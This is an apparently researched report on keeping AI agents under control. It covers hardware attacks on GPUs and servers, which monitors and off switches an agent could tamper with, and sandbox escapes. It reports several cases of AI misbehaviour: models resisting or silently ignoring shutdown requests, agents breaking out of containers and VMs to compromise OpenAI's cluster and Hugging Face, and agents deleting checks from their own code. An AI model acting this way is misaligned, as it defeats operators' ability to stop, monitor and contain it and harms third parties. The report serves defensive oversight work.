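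The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack obtained root on all four GPU models with error correction (ECC) on, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000. The article also reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 and that there is no patch.

According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, NVIDIA advises operators to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and choose data-centre products when they need more assurance. OSG warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. A lasting solution needs new hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program activates each row.

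Monitoring may help because the attack takes time to prepare. With ECC on, the researchers spent about four days finding suitable weak cells on their A6000, although the takeover took less than two minutes. During those days, an operator could notice an unusual number of corrected errors. But NVIDIA's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator should respond to the first sudden rise. Weak cells also differ from card to card, so giving an agent short jobs on different GPUs would leave it less time to study each one.

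The table summarises the five attacks. All of them need only an ordinary account that can run programs on the GPU.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Consequence | Does ECC stop it? | Does the IOMMU stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Ruins AI models in GPU memory | Yes | No, because it stays within the GPU |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Full access to the GPU's and host's memory | Yes | Protects the host, not GPU memory |
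| GeForge | RTX A6000 and RTX 3060 | Full access to the GPU's and host's memory | Yes | Protects the host, not GPU memory |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Theft of keys and models, root on the host | Yes | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Crashes and root on the host, both shown with ECC on only on the A6000 | No | Stops one route to root but not the other |

### Are data-centre AI chips vulnerable?

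The largest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. None of the five attacks has flipped bits in HBM on a GPU. The GPUHammer researchers' website reports no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, a smaller model. GPUThor also flipped no bits on the A10, L4 and L40, data-centre cards that do not use HBM.

Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) reports bit flips in six HBM2 chips. The chips were on special test boards, which let researchers control memory far more directly than a program on a GPU can. Susceptibility varied considerably from chip to chip, and at least one had an undocumented defence.

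Error correction may also be hiding the problem. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams answer "Currently, no" when asked whether their attacks affect the A100 and the newer H100, but they suggest that error correction inside the memory chips probably masks single flips. If so, cells may have changed even if a test finds no flips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with this correction turn it on automatically.

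The A100 and later server GPUs can also limit a memory failure to the program that triggered it, so a crash is less likely to affect other users. But their main error correction, like the A6000's, could miss three bit flips in the same block if someone found a way to produce them. For now, GPUs with HBM are the safer choice for running untrusted code, although nobody has shown that they would withstand a stronger attack.

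### Voltage and clock speed as a security boundary

Software can also cause errors in a processor through its power controls. At a given clock speed, a chip needs enough voltage for each signal to arrive before the next step begins. If the voltage is too low or the clock too fast, the chip may calculate the wrong result. Someone who can change these settings may therefore be able to interfere with a calculation they can't read or alter directly.

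In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo used control of a Nexus 6 phone's kernel to attack TrustZone, a protected area of the processor that should remain secure even if an attacker controls the kernel. They needed no physical access to the phone's circuits. By pushing the clock speed and voltage outside the safe range, they recovered an encryption key from TrustZone and made it accept code without a valid signature. The attack worked because TrustZone ran on the same power and clock settings that the kernel controlled. They proposed hardware limits to stop software from selecting an unsafe combination of clock speed and voltage.

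*Plundervolt*, published by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues in December 2019, used a similar weakness in Intel processors. The attacker needed root access to lower the voltage while SGX, Intel's protected area, was working. The resulting errors let the researchers work out encryption keys. Intel released an update that locks the voltage control and lets a remote user check that the lock is on. The lock also stops people from lowering the voltage to make their laptops cooler and more efficient, as some had done.

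An agent with root on an ordinary server would gain little from either method, since it already controls the machine. The danger arises when the machine contains something that even root should not reach, such as another customer's protected data. Manufacturers also rely on hardware restrictions to limit what their own products can do. Amir (November 2026) reported in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that a voltage disturbance had unlocked memory on a card NVIDIA designed to be less capable than the A100.

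The power caps and clock limits that agents might use to save energy are much safer than direct control of voltage. NVIDIA's management tool accepts a power cap only between a minimum and maximum set for the card, so an operator can let an agent adjust power without giving it the means to cause errors in the chip.

### What control beneath the operating system allows

A server's management controller is a small computer that administrators use to restart and reinstall the server remotely, and it can change much more than power settings. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in controller firmware from American Megatrends, whose products also contained the 18 flaws that NVIDIA's researchers found. The new flaw let an attacker bypass the controller's login and received the maximum severity score of 10.

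An attacker needed to reach the controller's management interface, either over the network or from the server itself. A separate management network blocks only the first route, so an agent with root on the server might still use the internal connection. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from several manufacturers, including the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight GPUs for AI work.

An attacker who controls the management controller can install malicious firmware that survives erasing the disks and reinstalling the operating system. The controller also supplies many of the temperature, fan and power readings that administrators see, so the attacker could falsify them. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could damage components by applying too much voltage, make the motherboard unusable, or force the server to restart endlessly.

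The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to address it. CISA adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it. Its notice did not identify the attackers or victims, or report any damage to hardware, though the access the flaw gives would make such damage possible.

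American Megatrends released a patch in March 2025 that restores the login check, but each server manufacturer had to include it in its own firmware before operators could install it. The patch may not remove malicious firmware that an intruder has already installed, so operators also need a trustworthy way to check what the controller is running. Secure boot can help by refusing firmware without a valid signature, if the controller supports it and an intruder can't turn it off.

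### How much expertise do these attacks still need?

The GPU attacks required specialists. NVIDIA and the memory manufacturers do not publish many of the relevant details, so the researchers had to work them out through experiments. Hu and colleagues lost several weeks because an existing tool gave them incorrect information about the GPU's memory. The University of Toronto team behind three of the attacks took about 15 months to get from a few bit flips to defeating ECC, reporting GPUHammer to NVIDIA in January 2025 and GPUThor in April 2026. In its two most recent papers, the team reports using language models only to edit text.

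Repeating an attack takes less expertise than discovering it. The researchers have released code for GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, and the Toronto team planned to release the code for GPUThor on 15 November 2026. Operators can therefore no longer assume that only the original researchers could carry out these attacks, although an attacker would still need a vulnerable GPU and time to find its weak cells.

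Agents can now do some of the work that makes hardware attacks slow and expensive for people. For example, ProcReverser investigates undocumented processor behaviour, and uGen writes demonstration attacks. People directed both systems to do this, as they did with SCAgent's search for side channels on iPhones, so these cases are not evidence that an agent would start such an attack on its own.

In the agent escapes that became public in the summer of 2026, agents found easier routes than hardware flaws. The Next Web notes that neither OpenAI's agents in July nor the Chinese model Kimi K3, which left its sandbox during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in August, needed such a flaw. An operator deciding what to fix first should therefore start with excess permissions, shared passwords and unpatched software. Hardware attacks matter more once those routes are closed, especially on shared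 workstation GPUs where agents can run any code.

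## Which monitors and off switches can be trusted when an agent controls part of the machine?

When an agent may have overstepped its limits, the operator needs records the agent could not have altered and an off switch it cannot block. Both depend on how much of the machine the agent controls. An agent with root on a server can influence nearly everything the server reports about itself, but not a power meter in the rack outside the server. Good monitoring achieves little without a working off switch. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff knew within about 15 minutes that something was wrong with a training agent that had reached the internet, but they did not end the run until more than two hours later.

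### The reference monitor

James P. Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor. This component checks each attempt by a program to use data or a device, and allows or refuses it. Programs must not be able to tamper with the monitor or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

Much ordinary monitoring does not meet these conditions. A log that the agent's own program writes is not tamper-proof, because the agent normally controls that program's account. An ordinary account cannot tamper with a check in the kernel, but a device with direct memory access can bypass the check unless an IOMMU restricts which memory the device can access. The size condition is the hardest to meet on a modern server, because the kernel and its drivers contain far more code than anyone could fully verify.

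Anderson's conditions apply to components that allow or refuse access. A monitor that only keeps records can't prevent anything, but it has to meet the same conditions before people can rely on its records.

### The lowest layer the agent controls

The tamper-proof condition leads to a simple rule. Take a server that runs virtual machines and number its layers from the bottom up: 1 for firmware, 2 for the hypervisor and the host's operating system, 3 for a virtual machine's kernel, and 4 for the programs inside that virtual machine. Whoever controls one layer can usually change the layers above it. Let *a* be the lowest layer the agent controls, and *s* the highest layer that handles a signal on its way to the person who reads it. The signal is out of the agent's reach if

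*s* < *a*.

An agent with root inside a virtual machine controls layer 3, so the operator can still rely on the hypervisor's records, but that machine's kernel events are in doubt. An agent with root on the host controls layer 2, so the operator can rely only on the firmware and on equipment outside the server. When *s* equals *a*, whether the monitor can be trusted depends on what separates it from the agent within that layer, such as different accounts or virtual machines.

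How far a monitor can be trusted depends on the lowest layer of the machine that the agent controls. A signal the agent could have changed fails this test, though it may still be accurate.

Records that reached another machine before the agent gained control are still good evidence of what happened up to that point, provided the agent cannot take control of that machine too. On a cluster where root access on one node gives root access on all of them, a log server inside the cluster is no safer than a log on the agent's own node.

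Signals from lower layers are harder to alter but usually contain less information about what the agent was doing. The kernel can record which program opened which file. The hypervisor mostly detects activity in memory, on disks and on the network, and a power meter measures only watts. An operator needs the detailed records to understand an event and the cruder ones to check whether the detailed records are plausible.

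*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed logs for 14 categories of threat and lists tampering with telemetry among the methods of attack. The logs would include the documents an agent retrieves and the output of its tools. A kernel log or power meter could not show that one of those documents contained a hidden instruction. But the application produces most of these records, which puts them in the top layer, and the proposal does not cover conventional software flaws, so an operator would have to protect the layers underneath by other means.

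The table applies the rule to six common signals.

| Signal | What produces it | Access that puts it in doubt | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process logs | The program itself | The program's account, or any layer beneath it | Kernel events, or records kept by the service that runs the model |
| Kernel events, such as programs starting | The kernel of the host or virtual machine | Root on that system, or any layer beneath it | The hypervisor's records for a virtual machine, network records for a host |
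| GPU telemetry | The GPU's sensors and firmware, by way of the driver | Root on the system where the driver runs, or control of the GPU's firmware | Total server power, from the management controller or an external meter |
| Management-controller readings | The controller's firmware | An administrator's login to the controller, or a flaw that gives the same control | An external power meter |
| Network records | Switches and firewalls outside the server | An administrator's login to that equipment, or to the machine that stores the records | Records from the other end of the connection |
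| External power meter | A meter in the rack's power supply | A login to the meter, or to the system that stores its readings | A second meter further up the supply, or the electricity bill |

Two monitoring signals are independent only if no single kind of access would make both untrustworthy. A dashboard that displays GPU telemetry provides no independent check on that telemetry. The management controller is a weaker check than a meter outside the machine, because an agent with root on the host may be able to reach the controller. Attestation, a signed statement of which monitoring software a machine loaded, can add some assurance.

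### Checking GPU readings against total power

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a server's power while an agent worked through 50 programming tasks. The agent's model had 27 billion parameters and ran on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. Together, the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was running and about 150 watts while the agent used tools, for example to run shell commands and tests.

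The whole server averaged 1,406 watts and the GPUs used 785, so GPU telemetry alone missed about 44% of the energy. The main processors used 333 watts, memory used 14, and the remaining 274 went mostly to fans and losses in power conversion.

An operator could use such figures to check GPU telemetry against an external meter. Everything except the GPUs drew about 620 watts on average. If that draw stays roughly constant, the meter should show about 1,420 watts while the model runs and 770 while tools run. The assumption is reasonable here because the processors stayed active during tool use.

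Suppose the GPU telemetry shows 150 watts for an hour, but the meter shows 1,420. The telemetry does not explain about 650 of those watts. The two processors have a combined rating of 660 watts and already averaged 333, so running at full load could account for about half of the unexplained power. Faster fans might explain some of the rest, but the operator would still have good reason to suspect that the GPUs were busy and to investigate. A much smaller unexplained amount would prove little, since a demanding set of tests could also cause it.

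This comparison works best when the GPUs should be idle. If the two GPUs always drew either 800 or 150 watts, their average of 785 watts means that the model was running about 98% of the time. High power is therefore normal while an agent works, and a power reading doesn't show whether the GPUs are busy with the assigned task or with something else. It also doesn't identify the program or the user.

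Power is also a poor measure of how much text a model produces. In another test on the same server, where the model answered many users' requests at once, raising the rate from one to 16 requests per second produced 3.7 times as much text but increased total power by only 16%. To find out how much text a model has written and for whom, an operator needs records from the service that runs the model.

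Infrequent readings hide short events. Luo and colleagues read the GPUs' energy counters ten times a second and the server's total power once a second. A meter that reports one average per minute would miss many of the pauses for tool use, though it would still reveal a GPU that runs all night.

Luo and colleagues had no external meter and took their total from the server's management controller, so the 44% compares readings from two of the server's own instruments. They also read the processors' power through both the host's operating system and the management controller, and the two readings differed by no more than 0.6%. That is encouraging, although both readings could depend on the same sensors.

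The study covers one server, whose processors draw an unusual amount of power for a machine with two GPUs. Before giving an agent access to a server, an operator who wants to use this method should measure the server's normal range with an external meter.

### Asking an agent to stop

The reference-monitor conditions also apply to off switches. An agent can tamper with a shutdown command that runs on a machine it controls, and a request for the agent to shut itself down works only if the agent complies.

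In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether models would let a shutdown command run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that 13 models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of this command would start a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

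Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced resistance more in some models than in others. With such an instruction in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the model was instructed that the shutdown took priority over everything else.

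Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the opposite for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% after an equally strict instruction. The difference probably comes from where the researchers put the instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, cites Palisade's finding that an instruction to allow shutdown made most models more likely to resist if it was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank anything the user types, so a developer who wants to be sure a model will stop would naturally put the instruction there.

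Some critics blamed ambiguous instructions, because the models had to finish a list of problems but also accept a shutdown that prevented them from finishing. Palisade's researchers agreed that ambiguity could explain some of the behavior, but not all of it. They thought reinforcement learning had most likely taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions, but said this needed more research. OpenAI later found a similar pattern in its own agents.

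Thorstad objects to reading the results as evidence of a wider danger. The experiment used a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. He also cites a follow-up in which researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to request problems, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers said that the shutdown would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

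These are strong objections to the idea that the models wanted to survive, but they don't make a written instruction a dependable off switch. Grok 4's resistance ranged from 2% to 97% depending on the wording of the instruction and probably its position. In an emergency, an operator can't run experiments first to find a version that works.

Newer models stop much more reliably, at least when they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models could use a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

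The researchers also ran tests without the signature tool. In some, they hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. An outsider might place a request there, so the agent should ignore it. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop when asked, with signature check | Failed to stop when asked, without signature check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request, without signature check |
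|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to verify requests, the models tended to either ignore real ones or obey hidden ones. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a hidden request but often ignored a real one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. A signature check helps with real requests, though it doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was authentic.

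On the command-line tasks, agents that kept working after a request to stop most often called the request suspicious, although few used the tool that would have shown whether it was genuine. Others said that the task came first or that their work was nearly ready to submit. When one request told Kimi K3 to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, the model decided to hurry and finish before the budget ran out.

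In the tests without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that checks only for refusals would miss them.

These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's because the tasks and instructions differ. Biyani and colleagues also measured only whether a model would agree to stop. In the programming and command-line tests, nothing the models wrote ran, so the results do not show whether an agent could defeat an off switch on a real machine.

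### Stopping an agent from outside

*The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output does nothing by itself. If a model writes a command to prevent its own shutdown, the command takes effect only when a program runs it. An operator can therefore stop an agent without its cooperation, by refusing to run its commands or by stopping the model from producing more output.

OpenAI does the second with a system called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every use of a model in the company's research, including training, evaluation and data processing. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is one of several safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

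OpenAI can stop an AI model in development within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The halt happens in the software that runs the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote an experiment did not include a way to stop it. The delay arises because the system briefly reuses recent permission checks instead of repeating them for every output. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

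An agent can still act in the 35 seconds before the halt takes effect. The model that Luo and colleagues tested wrote about 48 tokens (short pieces of text) per second when it handled one request at a time. At that speed, an agent would produce about 1,700 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for several commands. OpenAI's models may be faster or slower.

If Control Room fails, OpenAI's research models stop producing output. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself and the other models. But an ordinary fault in Control Room can also interrupt a large amount of research.

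The design does well on Anderson's coverage condition, since research models cannot run without it. Whether it is tamper-proof depends on keeping agents away from the software that runs the models and from the accounts that administer that software. That is easier during research, when models work in sandboxes without internet access, than after OpenAI gives a model to its employees. The model can then reach the company's source code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. An operator in a similar position should make sure that no agent can change the halt mechanism's code or settings without human approval. Only people with access to that code can judge whether the mechanism is small enough to verify.

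The September incident shows how much time a faster halt could save. An agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful question and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

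The agent had access for about 2 hours and 40 minutes. If staff had ordered a 35-second halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have had access for about 16 minutes, nearly all of them before anyone knew of the problem. Shortening that further would mainly require faster detection or an automatic stop that works. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers of its network controls. Its system is again supposed to stop a job automatically when a model reaches the internet. After the failure in September, testing that stop regularly is as important as making it fast.

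Cutting off a model's output does not stop programs the agent has already started, such as a cryptocurrency miner or a long training job, because they can run without further commands from the model. To stop them, an operator has to cancel the jobs through the scheduler, shut down the virtual machine through the hypervisor, or switch off the server. The off switch must be outside the agent's control, so if the agent has root on the host, the operator needs one outside the server, such as a remotely controlled power outlet. Switching off the power is a poor first response to a minor alert because it also stops other users' work and erases evidence in the server's memory.

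US politicians have proposed making off switches compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down. On 18 September, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Stan notes that experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and their developer may not control all of them. Control Room has the same limit, since it can stop only models that run on OpenAI's own research systems. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own GPUs needs their own way to stop it, preferably from a machine where the agent has no account.

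## Do containers and virtual machines hold a capable agent?

A monitor or off switch on the host is out of an agent's reach only while the agent stays in its sandbox. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of containers and took control of one of the company's clusters. The next month, the security company Trail of Bits reported that an agent had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. The same agent failed to escape from a microVM but crashed the host while trying.

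### What each sandbox shares with the host

An agent needs to use the processor, store files and, usually, connect to a network. The software that provides these things handles requests from the agent, so a flaw in it may let the agent escape the sandbox. A sandbox is stronger when the agent can reach less of this software.

A program in a container sends its system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in any part of the kernel that these calls reach could let the program escape. Flaws in the software that sets up the container could do the same. *ClawLess* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 published flaws in the container software Docker over ten years, five of them with a severity above 9 out of 10.

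A system-call filter rejects calls that the agent's task does not need. It has to cover every variant of a call it rejects, because Linux has pairs of calls that do almost the same thing. The calls it allows still run in the host's kernel.

Google's gVisor goes further. It is an ordinary program that sits between the agent and the kernel and handles most system calls itself. Lu and colleagues found only one published flaw in gVisor in ten years. Such counts are a rough guide, because they also depend on how hard people have looked, and some flaws never receive an official number.

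An agent in a virtual machine shares the hypervisor with the host, along with the software that imitates a disk, a network card and other devices. On Linux, these are commonly KVM, a hypervisor inside the host's kernel, and QEMU, which imitates the devices. QEMU can imitate a wide range of devices, and each one the operator turns on adds code that must be free of flaws. Firecracker, which runs microVMs, imitates only a few devices, but it also relies on KVM, so a flaw in KVM can threaten systems that use either program.

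| Sandbox | What the agent shares with the host | Code that must be free of flaws | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | The kernel, its drivers and the container software | Weakest boundary |
| Container with a system-call filter | The parts of the kernel behind the permitted calls | Those parts, the filter and the container software | Someone has to work out which calls each task needs |
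| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A program that answers most system calls | That program and the kernel functions it uses | The host's kernel still handles some requests |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor and a few imitated devices | The hypervisor and a small device program | Supports fewer devices and operating systems |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU and KVM) | The hypervisor and many imitated devices | The hypervisor and a large device program | Much more code than a microVM |

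The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum for strong isolation, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove further privileges. However, Lu and colleagues note that setting up virtual machines requires high privileges on the host, and that an agent inside one has more trouble working with the host's files and programs.

### What a GPU adds

When an agent in a container uses a GPU, its requests go to the driver in the host's kernel. A system-call filter gives little protection here. Lu and colleagues could match most system calls to a clear permission, such as reading or writing a file, but the meaning of a call to a device depends on the device. A filter that allows GPU use must therefore let through requests that only the driver can interpret.

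An operator using a virtual machine can instead give it the whole GPU. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine, where a flaw in it does less harm, but the host now depends on the IOMMU and its settings, and on the GPU's own firmware. Rowhammer attacks on the memory of some workstation GPUs have also given ordinary programs root on the host.

Needing direct access to a GPU can also rule out the safer kind of virtual machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested self-spreading agents in a sealed network of virtual machines. They chose QEMU over a minimal program such as Firecracker, partly because some machines needed direct GPU access and others ran Windows. They put each GPU in its own IOMMU group, but still describe direct GPU access as weakening the boundary.

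An agent that only needs answers from a language model does not need a GPU in its sandbox. In their main experiments, Guan and colleagues kept the GPUs on separate servers, and the virtual machines sent questions through a simple relay that gave no access to files or a command line. That arrangement does not help an agent whose task is to write and test GPU code.

### How well agents escape from containers

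Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute built a benchmark of 18 tasks, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). The researchers planted a known weakness in each task, and the agent had to escape its container and read a file outside it. Some weaknesses were configuration mistakes, such as a container with too many privileges, and others were known flaws in the kernel or the container software. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still confined to the virtual machine.

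GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts. They did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than 30 minutes, which mostly involved configuration mistakes. Both succeeded 40% of the time at medium difficulty, and neither solved any task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

Within two months of the paper's first release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Its attempts could be 40 times as long, which may explain part of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the agent had crashed the sandbox while trying to get out. A crash ends the attempt and is easy for an operator to notice.

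The researchers planted the weaknesses and did not monitor the agents as an operator would, so these results do not show how often an agent would escape from a well-configured container. But the models also found four unplanned ways out, some using default login details that the team had left in the virtual machine. An ordinary operator could also overlook a default password, since specialists building an escape test did.

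The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each of *n* agents has the same independent chance *p* of escaping, then

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a sandbox fails once in 10,000 attempts and 20,000 agents each try once to escape, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86%. The chance is higher if agents share what they learn. The OpenAI experiments behind the July incident launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues.

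### How the boundaries failed at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its agents in containers that had no direct internet access, but Artifactory, the package service they shared, could fetch files from outside. For the ExploitGym test, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do.

Artifactory, the shared service, failed first and repeatedly. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried and failed to get files it needed from the internet through Artifactory. By 26 May, other agents had obtained files this way by exploiting a flaw. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the service. The network-scanning alert came the next day, but staff let the test continue.

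The agents kept control of Artifactory until the outage in early July. OpenAI then blocked the flaw in the rebuilt service and reported it to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again. The rebuilt service kept the same design, in which thousands of sandboxes could send requests to a complicated program with an outside connection.

On 9 July, an agent gained root in the virtual machine that held its container, and a second agent did the same independently that night. OpenAI does not say which weakness they used. The second agent then tried to reach the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it as intended. It got out through Artifactory instead, because the controls made an exception for that service and agents could exploit it.

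**Hugging Face.** Once online, agents searched Hugging Face for material about their test. They exploited flaws in how the company processed datasets and used login details that its users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained root on at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after the first command on one worker. Excessive privileges helped them, because one worker's account could read a credential that gave access to systems far beyond that worker's job.

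Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and says the company's published software was clean. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took about 17,600 actions in five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July. Hugging Face used AI to analyze the log in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the job because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Other companies may want to prepare such a model in advance.

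On 19 July, agents found that the worker node, the server running Artifactory, used a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They adapted a public exploit, broke out of Artifactory's container and gained root on the node. From there they became administrators of the whole cluster. In a separate run on the same day, agents using a different model regained control of Artifactory with key material that earlier agents had left in its storage. Repairing the flaw after a break-in is therefore not enough, because the intruder may have left working keys behind.

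A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During the five and a half hours in between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI moved agents into microVMs, removed Artifactory, rebuilt the compromised cluster, and shut down the research model behind most of the activity. JFrog released a new version of Artifactory, and Willison (2026) counts eight flaws that the release notes credit OpenAI with finding. OpenAI now controls the network separately at the sandbox and in the cluster's infrastructure, and is building tools that use its own models to test whether the boundaries hold. The changes made by September did not prevent that month's incident, in which a training agent got online.

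The accounts of the cluster's takeover and the early alerts come from OpenAI alone, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber against virtual machines

OpenAI's agents broke out of containers. A small experiment from the same summer bears on whether a full virtual machine would have held them better. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes how OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, its model for security work, to find two unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

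The press reports about GPT-5.6-Cyber's escapes come from one blog post, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). An engineer asked an agent based on the model to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The host was a development computer with an AMD Zen 3 processor and Debian 12, an older version of Linux that gets security fixes but few other changes. After each success, the engineer strengthened the set-up and let the agent try again.

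| Set-up | Weaknesses the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU and KVM on Debian 12 | A kernel flaw published a few weeks earlier | Host froze after about an hour |
| The same, with the latest Debian 12 kernel | Two publicly known bugs in a networking library, still present in Debian 12 | Escape |
| QEMU and the networking library rebuilt from the newest source code, with few features | Three unknown flaws, and one that Linux developers had fixed but Debian 12 had not | Escape |
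| Firecracker | Kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed | Host froze, no escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but only two were completed. In the first case, the host froze before the agent got out. The engineer had no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work, which is plausible. The post describes one series of trials on one computer, so it gives no success rate.

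Some of the conditions favoured the agent. The engineer had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent tried to use this, but the method was too unreliable. The agent's own program ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, so that a crash inside the virtual machine would not end the run. This made cheating possible, but the engineer accepted the risk because a person could check the final exploit. A person had to restart the computer whenever it froze, but the agent otherwise needed little help. It worked for about 12 hours, dropped approaches that failed, and read source code and research papers to find new ones.

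Several ordinary precautions did stop the agent. It found a flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can use, blocked access to the file the agent was targeting. The agent couldn't exploit another flaw because the virtual machine had no display. Leaving out a feature reduces the code an agent can attack.

Firecracker did best, but one failed escape attempt is weak evidence, and Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time. On a shared host, the crash alone would have stopped other users' work.

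### Two designs that assume a hostile agent

Guan and colleagues designed their containment on the principle that every control must sit where the agent cannot reach it. On several occasions, an agent changed its own code after a failure, though nobody had instructed it to. The code included a list of addresses the agent was not allowed to attack, and agents removed their target from the list. In other cases, an agent deleted a check that kept its copies from starting. These edits did not break the containment because the controls that mattered were outside the virtual machines.

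There were four layers, all run by the host or by supporting servers:

1. A firewall on the host blocked all traffic from the virtual machines except a few permitted kinds.
2. A relay answered requests for web pages and software from a stock of files that the team had downloaded beforehand, so the agents could install packages without internet access.
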